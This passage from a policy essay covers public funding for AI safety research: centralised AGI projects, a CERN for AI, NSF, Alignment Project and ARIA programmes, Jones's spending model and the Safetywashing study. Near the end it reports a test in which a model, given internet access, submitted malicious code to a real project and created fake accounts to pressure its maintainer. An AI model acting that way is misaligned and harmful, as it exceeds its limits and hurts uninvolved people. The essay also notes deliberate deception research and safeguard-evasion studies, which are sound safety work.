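Hastings-Woodhouse asks how the government could centralise AGI development more safely, but takes no position on whether it should. Her answers are based partly on interviews with experts. She announces four priorities but sets out three. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to make powerful AI do what people intend. It should remain able to abandon rapid development if it finds it cannot proceed safely. It should also plan from the start for the time after AGI, including how to use a decisive advantage without violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty.

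The first priority does not depend on having a lead, since evidence that a model deceives its developers is useful however close a rival is. The second depends heavily on a lead, because a leader who thinks that stopping means defeat will look for reasons to continue. The third is harder still, because a rival has no particular reason to believe that a country able to dominate it will choose not to. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a peaceful plan may be impossible, in which case she would put diplomacy first.

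She also proposes seven safety features. The last column gives a rough judgement of how well each would survive a close race.

| Feature | What it would do | With a rival close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Bring warnings from technical staff to leaders quickly | Still works |
| Pause protocols | Stop development when a model crosses a risk threshold | Weak, since every pause costs some of the lead |
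| Board oversight | Let technical experts block new training or wider permissions | Legal power remains, but pressure to approve grows |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have separate teams estimate the chance of catastrophe | Still works, though leaders may ignore the results |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals and prepare for theft, threats and crises | Most needed |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries keep an agreement | Most needed, and could make a pause affordable |
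| Automated research plan | Limit how far AI may speed up AI research | Weakest, since it gives up speed when speed matters most |

She describes information escalation in the most detail. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and whenever they had increased effective computing power, which includes improvements in methods, by a set factor. In 2025 OpenAI's own rules required tests at every doubling of effective computing power, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. During a hundredfold increase, a project would therefore test its models six times under OpenAI's rule, three times under Anthropic's and twice under Google DeepMind's.

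For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a system like CRITIC, which American agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Under the proposal, staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case. A company could adopt most of these measures now, which weakens them as an argument for a state project, though a good reporting system is worth having in either.

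The features that stop work, by contrast, use up the project's lead. If each of the six tests held up development for two weeks, together they would take 12 weeks, which is nearly all of a three-month lead but a small part of a two-year one. Centralising American development removes the American rivals but leaves the Chinese ones, which are the ones the commission's supporters talk about. To keep its power to pause, a project would need a long lead or an agreement that the other side could verify.

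Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the commission behind the $32 billion target, argued in 2025 that states could deter one another without an agreement, by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time but could also lead to war. If a project became too well defended for hackers and saboteurs, a rival could stop it only with missiles. A centralised project would make the problem worse in one respect, by giving an enemy fewer and more obvious targets.

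### A CERN for AI

Countries could also build advanced AI together. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called for something similar in AI since 2017. Supporters hope a shared laboratory would give public researchers the computing power of a large company, publish work that benefits everyone, and give countries a reason to cooperate.

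Proposals for a government-run AGI project differ on whether it should build frontier models. In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues described an international project that would do only safety research, with public computing power and access to companies' models. They worried that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most needed them. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a European-led laboratory that would develop advanced general-purpose AI itself, at an estimated cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went furthest, proposing in 2023 a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

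These plans would affect a race to build AGI in different ways. Ho and colleagues' project would not compete with anyone. The European laboratory would be another frontier developer, and its effect would depend on how careful it was and whether it published methods that could speed up others. The consortium would end the race, but only if the United States and China both agreed to stop their own companies and each could check that the other had done so. Governments able to agree on that could probably also agree on a limit for everyone, and might not need a shared laboratory.

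Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, argues that research on AI risks should be international because few countries have enough data, computing power and experts of their own. He also thinks an international body would be more independent. Yet he concludes that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work, because CERN grew out of unusual historical conditions and particle physics is an unusual kind of research.

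The conditions that shaped CERN look hard to repeat for AGI. After the Second World War, many of Europe's physicists had left for the United States, and no European country could easily afford a leading accelerator alone. CERN had no private particle physics industry to compete with, whereas an AGI laboratory would have to outbid some of the richest companies in the world for staff. CERN's founders excluded military work and required it to publish its results. This was possible because its discoveries had little direct military use, but the members of an AGI laboratory would have good reason to keep dangerous results secret. Physicists also had to travel to the accelerator, while AI researchers can use a supercomputer remotely.

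But these differences count more against a laboratory that builds frontier models than against one for safety research. Countries have less reason to hide a method for detecting deception by a model than a method for training a stronger one, and much safety research needs far less computing power. Some safety research would still be sensitive, since criminals could use a list of ways to break a model's safeguards.

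Frazier prefers a body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose experts regularly assess what scientists know. This would be much cheaper and would suit a field whose researchers are spread around the world. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is already something similar. However, such a panel summarises others' research, so it will have little independent work to summarise if nobody outside the companies can afford to study advanced models.

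### European plans and the Swiss model

European leaders have used the CERN comparison for plans that are much looser than the original. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. In February 2025 she announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI, which she also compared to a CERN for AI. The gigafactories are meant for companies and scientists who want to train very large models. They could help European safety researchers who got a share of the machines, but their main purpose is to make Europe more competitive.

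RAISE, the European Commission's virtual research institute, is closer to a shared laboratory, though it has no single site. Its pilot budget is far too small to build AGI, at about 0.3 per cent of what the Centre for Future Generations thought a European laboratory would need. The budget funds both capabilities and safety research, so RAISE is a general AI programme with a safety component.

Switzerland has gone further in one respect, because its public institutions have built a large language model themselves. The federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the model, Apertus, in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ in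 total. Meta used about six times as many for its largest Llama 3.1 model a year earlier. Apertus was well behind the best models when it was released, and that version has fallen further behind since.

Apertus's developers wanted a transparent model that works in many languages, complies with European law and does not depend on foreign companies. None of these aims is mainly about preventing severe harm, so Apertus is not a safety project either. It is still unusually useful to safety researchers, because its developers published the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data along with the finished model. If Apertus behaves strangely, a researcher can search that data for the examples that caused the behavior. Most companies that release downloadable models do not publish their training data.

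## Public money reserved for safety research

Apertus helps safety researchers, although its developers built it for other reasons. Critics of general AI funding usually argue that a government should pay for safety work directly rather than wait for such by-products. They prefer reserved funding, which is public money that recipients may spend only on safety research. But their objection to general funding can also apply to reserved funding, because a safety project can cause capability spillover, publish methods that careless developers copy, and train people whom companies then hire.

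### NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF invited proposals for $20 million in grants over two years in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Open Philanthropy gave $5 million towards the programme, but NSF alone chose the winners. NSF planned about nine awards a year, of up to $800,000 for smaller projects and $1.5 million for larger ones. Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system, under what conditions it would hold and how they would check.

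NSF also refused to fund projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better ordinary performance, such as higher accuracy. Under this rule, a vision system for driverless cars would not qualify just because it misses fewer stop signs, but a monitor that detects when the system can't reliably interpret its surroundings and stops the car probably would. None of the other funders discussed here has drawn the line between safety research and general AI research so clearly.

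NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. This exclusion is harder to defend on safety grounds, because it seems to cover much of the work on people who trick models into ignoring their safety training.

Cooper (2024) reported in June that 11 projects would share $10.9 million. Judging by NSF's summaries, most concern robots, vehicles, power grids or general methods for systems that act in uncertain surroundings. University of Virginia researchers, for example, are generating rare but realistic traffic situations to find failures in driverless-car software. Only two summaries are mainly about generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The programme may therefore prevent accidents but do little about the systems that worry people most.

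NSF has since archived the call, whose last deadline was in January 2024. Some of the longer grants could run until 2028, and there seems to be no published evaluation of the results. At its planned size, the programme cost about $10 million a year, roughly 1% of what NSF spends on AI research.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic also contribute, as do charities and public bodies. Another funder, CIFAR, backed neural networks in 2004. So the fund is only partly public, and at least a fifth of it comes from companies with a commercial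 interest in the results.

In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute reports receiving more than 800 applications for grants from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and funded 60, or about one in thirteen of all applications. The average grant is about £450,000.

*The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five tests for a first application: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and a team that can deliver. None of them covers whether the project would also speed up progress in AI capabilities.

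One of the winning projects shows why that matters. Researchers at Stanford are studying a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. They want to make training outcomes more predictable so that developers can steer models towards safer behaviour. They will also test whether a related change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, even developers with no interest in the safety benefit will have a reason to adopt the change.

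Other projects seem much less likely to have this effect. A team led by economists at Yale and MIT is studying how rules, incentives and control over what an AI system remembers could shape its behaviour. This research could help regulators or companies supervise AI agents, but it probably wouldn't make the next model much more capable.

The institute promised a second round for summer 2026. Its page for applicants, *The Alignment Project*, now says that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely this year, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. It is too early to judge the research. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, so many of the first 60 will still be running.

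### Safeguarded AI

The largest of the three programmes is the £59 million *Safeguarded AI*, run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research that might well fail. Under the original plan, researchers would keep a powerful AI inside a secure facility and use it to produce narrower systems, each with a mathematical guarantee that it would behave safely in its particular job.

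In *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA offered £18 million for one British non-profit to do the machine-learning part of the programme. By November it had cancelled the award without choosing a winner. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to produce now seemed likely to be developed without it.

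This was a sensible use of the counterfactual test. It also shows how soon a plan can need changing, since ARIA had published the original only in early 2024.

Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million into open-source tools. Programmers and AI agents would use them to write software along with a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also gives a political reason for the change. An international agreement to release powerful AI only through secure "gatekeepers" looked less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society harder to attack.

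The programme is due to end in December 2027, and its tools are still under development. ARIA has focused the practical projects on cybersecurity, with a call for applications that was open until 1 July 2026. It has said it will review applications in quarterly batches and expects to fund only a few. In an earlier project, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. This work might one day prevent drug shortages, but it is far from a method for controlling a frontier AI model.

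### A third of research budgets

All three programmes are small compared with what prominent researchers have asked for. In a 2024 *Science* article, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

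US government agencies outside the Pentagon spent $3.3 billion on AI research in fiscal 2025. A third of that would be $1.1 billion, over a hundred times the yearly cost of NSF's safety programme. The gap is much smaller if safety is defined broadly. If 10% to 15% of NSF's AI grants already go to "trustworthy AI", as the Federation of American Scientists estimated, the agency already spends between a third and a half of what a one-third share would require.

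The fraction is a political target, and nobody has derived it from an estimate of what safety research needs. It is easy to remember and check, but a government could meet it by cutting other AI research instead of spending more on safety. If it spent $1.1 billion of a $3.3 billion budget on safety, then cut the total to the $2.2 billion that the White House requested for 2026 without reducing safety spending, the share would rise from a third to a half. That cut would please someone who thinks general research shortens the time available for safety work, but not someone who thinks it trains the next safety researchers.

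Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, makes the more modest proposal that American agencies move 5% to 10% of their existing AI research funds to security and assurance, meaning work that shows whether a system is reliable. On the same $3.3 billion, that would be $165 million to $330 million. Kraprayoon expects companies to fix failures that their customers notice, such as rude chatbots and car crashes, but to neglect the unexpected abilities of larger models, protection against theft by foreign states, and accidents caused by many AI agents acting at once. Public money should make more difference in those neglected areas.

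### Jones's calculation

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates the right amount to spend from the size of the danger. He starts with the value that American agencies place on a life when they write safety rules, which is about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Average output per person is about $85,000 a year, so removing the risk would be worth more than a year of the country's output (GDP). Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 per person a year, or about 6% of GDP.

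That would be the most worth paying if money could remove the whole risk. Jones therefore adds a term for how well the money works:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here *s* is the share of GDP to spend, δ (delta) is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. Valuing that life at $10 million makes *v* about 180. η (eta) is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it plausible that 1% more spending would cut the risk by at least 0.01%, for instance from 1% to 0.9999%. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

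The full model allows for diminishing returns. In its main version, half of the 1% risk will remain whatever anyone spends, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, a total of 1.58 years' GDP. This leaves about a third (0.5^1.58) of the removable half, so the total risk falls from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change from the main version | Best spending per year, as a share of GDP |
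|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes a tenth of the removable risk | Nothing |
| The risk is 0.1% | Nothing |

Jones then ran ten million simulations, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges. In 65.1% of them the best amount to spend was at least 1% of GDP a year, and in 33.1% it was zero. These results are based only on the benefits to people alive today. Giving some weight to one future generation raises the main estimate from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

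Jones's calculation is a good argument for spending heavily to reduce a 1% risk of extinction, but a much weaker guide to a research budget. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, roughly 70 times what federal agencies spend on all AI research. The few people who now know how to do safety research could not use that much well, and much of it would go into higher salaries, as Goolsbee found with other research subsidies. Jones also includes any spending that lowers the risk, which could mean vaccine factories or secure data centres as well as research grants.

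Jones makes clear that the effectiveness numbers are guesses, and the model doesn't account for spending that also raises the risk, as it would through capability spillover. In Jones's approximation, the benefit of the first dollar in the main version is about three times its cost. If spillover cancelled more than two thirds of that benefit, the best amount to spend would be zero.

*Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* uses a cruder model. It assumes that doubling the time available doubles progress on safety, but doubling the number of trained researchers multiplies progress by only about 1.4, because some steps have to follow others. Doubling the number of safety researchers is then worthwhile unless spillover from their work shortens the time left before dangerous AI by more than 29%, which would be 17 months if dangerous AI were 60 months away. That would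 take an extraordinary amount of spillover, so the model supports reserving money for safety research even if some of that research also speeds up AI development.

### The Safetywashing study

A funder also needs to know whether the work it pays for is safety research. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues looked at the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers use to show progress on safety. If a model's safety score rises whenever the model becomes more capable, a team could present capability progress as safety progress.

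The researchers first collected the scores of dozens of language models on common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to reduce these to one general capability score per model, which accounted for about three quarters of the differences between the models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to score worse on safety.

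The correlation was roughly 80% for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Both seem to largely measure general ability. Tests for knowledge that would help someone build weapons gave strongly negative correlations, as one would expect, since a model that knows more chemistry also knows more of the chemistry that is dangerous.

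About 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct. Small choices in how calibration was measured made a big difference to its correlation with capability. The Brier score, a common measure that mixes calibration with accuracy, had a correlation above 90%. Another measure, which isolates calibration error, had a correlation of only about 20%. A grant officer who did not know the difference could easily reward a team for using a bigger model rather than for improving calibration.

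Later work supports the idea that researchers can separate the two. Several of the same people helped create the MASK benchmark (2025), which first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* found that larger language models gained little protection against attacks from size alone, though they benefited more from training designed to resist attacks. It therefore seems that general AI research alone will not make models honest or resistant to attack.

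But a low correlation does not show that a project is free of spillover. Ren and colleagues measured whether more capable models score better on safety, whereas a funder worried about speed needs to know whether a new safety method makes models more capable. The Stanford optimiser might improve scores on a safety test that has nothing to do with capability and still cut the cost of training. A high correlation does not prove that a project is useless either, because it may partly reflect the fact that the companies with the most capable models also do the most safety training.

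### Safer products and earlier deployment

Some of the spillover from safety research to capabilities comes from the research's purpose. "Capability" can mean what a system is able to do, or what people can reliably get it to do. Alignment research aims to improve the second, so when it succeeds, the product becomes more useful. The best-known example is training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers.

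Governments present this as an advantage. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and said alignment research tackles it directly. Kraprayoon also cites a poll in which only 32% of Americans trusted AI, and points out that companies need better security before they can sell to regulated industries. More sales increase revenue, much of which frontier developers spend on the next model.

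In a more worrying version of this argument, safety research can increase the overall risk. Suppose a company will release a powerful system if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. Without more safety research the chance is 20%, so the company holds the system back. Safety research then cuts the chance to 4%, and the company releases the system. The system is five times safer, but the world now faces a 4% risk instead of none, because the company cares less than it should about harm to everyone else.

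The usual reply is that somebody would release the unsafe system anyway. In this example, the research reduces the overall risk if the chance of an unsafe release without it was above 20%, since a 20% chance of a 20% risk is 4%. That condition looks easy to meet, because several companies are racing and all of them have released models with known flaws. Even if a careful company waited, it would achieve little if a rival released a similar system a few months later.

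The reply is much weaker if safety research makes developers overconfident. If the company believes the risk has fallen to 4% when it has fallen only to 15%, the research helps only if an unsafe release would have been more than 75% likely without it. Developers could become overconfident if systems behave well until they reach some level of ability and then fail badly, because methods that worked on every earlier model would wrongly reassure them. If failures instead grow gradually, developers will see the problem coming, and even incomplete safety research reduces the damage.

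This favours research that helps people determine whether a system is safe over research that mainly makes it pleasant to use. Reliable test results can justify delaying a release as well as permitting one. It also favours theoretical work that companies would not pay for, although this is harder to connect to real systems and more of it will prove useless.

### The gain-of-function comparison

When NSF sought advice on safety grants, one commenter in an online discussion worried that the agency might pay for research that was itself dangerous. The commenter compared this to gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, hoping to learn which natural mutations to watch for. Critics say an accident could start the pandemic the research is supposed to prevent, and that American taxpayers have funded some of this work. The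 commenter thought it more likely, however, that much of the NSF money would go to pointless projects and a little to very valuable ones, with a modest benefit overall.

AI safety researchers sometimes create dangerous things on purpose. Some train small models to deceive people in order to study how to detect deception. Others search for ways round a model's safeguards, or measure how much it would help someone planning an attack. The Alignment Project accepts projects that investigate new threats as well as defences, provided they are relevant to safety.

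The comparison exaggerates the danger of most of this work. A small deceptive model on a university computer cannot spread like a virus, and researchers can delete it. Published attack methods are closer to the biological case, because criminals can copy them for free. But companies can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it, while a vaccine usually takes much longer to develop.

Safety tests on the most capable models can put outsiders at risk. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Still, a public safety body had let a dangerous system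 act on people who had nothing to do with the test, which is the kind of event that critics of virus research fear.

IFP, a Washington think tank, cites incidents reported by the institute, OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that companies already struggle to monitor and control new models. That would make the tests more necessary than before. They need containment like that used in virus laboratories, which a funder could require. Refusing to test dangerous models would mean that only their developers knew what the models could do.

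### Award rules and their costs

NSF's exclusion of ordinary performance gains is the simplest rule for limiting spillover, but reviewers must rely on the applicant's description, and a clever applicant can describe almost any project as safety research. The rule could also exclude work on robustness that makes systems both safer and more capable.

A funder could make the rule harder to evade by borrowing from the Safetywashing study. Applicants would name a safety measure that has a low correlation with general capability, then report their model's scores on that measure and on general capability before and after the project. They would also report any savings in training cost, which ordinary benchmarks don't measure. This would work well for experiments on existing models but badly for mathematical theory. It would also use computing time that university groups are already short of.

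ARIA went furthest in trying to stop ideas from leaking. The organisation that won its £18 million award would have had to work in a secure environment and take serious measures to protect its models and its ideas for algorithms. It would also have needed a board whose only duty was to serve humanity, and at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA barred companies and universities from running the project directly because it did not expect them to meet its standards of security and governance, though either could set up a separate non-profit to run it.

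Secrecy of this kind has serious drawbacks. A safety method protects nobody until developers use it, and outside researchers can't find mistakes in work they aren't allowed to read. Secrecy would also exclude many of the independent academics whom supporters of public funding want to help. Because ARIA cancelled the award, nobody knows whether the rules would have worked.

ARIA's policy for its new tools is nearly the opposite. They will be open source by default, and Dalrymple has said that frontier developers can use them to improve their models' formal reasoning. A proof checker gives a model in training a clear signal that is hard to cheat, because a proof must hold in every case, not only the cases someone thought to test. Dalrymple calls this a win for both sides, since models that are better at proofs will make the tools more valuable. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too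 fast could reasonably see it as a public subsidy for capabilities. The arguments for accepting it are that society badly needs secure software and that companies were going to train models on proofs anyway.

A funder can decide case by case which research to publish, instead of keeping all of it secret or publishing all of it. The Alignment Project decides on publication restrictions this way, although it could restrict a paper for commercial reasons as well as safety ones. A short delay would give companies time to repair a flaw before criminals read about it. But young academics need publications to find jobs, and some would avoid a grant if they did not know whether they could publish.

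The terms a government offers companies also matter. Kraprayoon proposes a consortium in which companies would provide computing power and access to their models. In return, they would get early access to the results and full rights to use them commercially. These terms would probably attract the companies, whose models safety researchers need. They would also give the leading developers first use of any spillover. A government could instead limit commercial use for a year or two, but the companies might then stay away.

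Governments can avoid some of these conflicts by funding subjects with little commercial value. IFP wants DARPA and NSF to fund research on verification, which would help governments check how other countries and companies are using AI chips. Better verification could make a slowdown possible without making any model more capable. But a government that funded only such subjects would leave alignment mostly to the companies.

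A strict ban on spillover could even do harm. It would rule out the safety programme in the earlier example, which speeds up safety research by four months and capabilities by one, and so shortens exposure by three months. It would still allow a project that speeds up safety research by one month without speeding up capabilities, although that shortens exposure by only one month.
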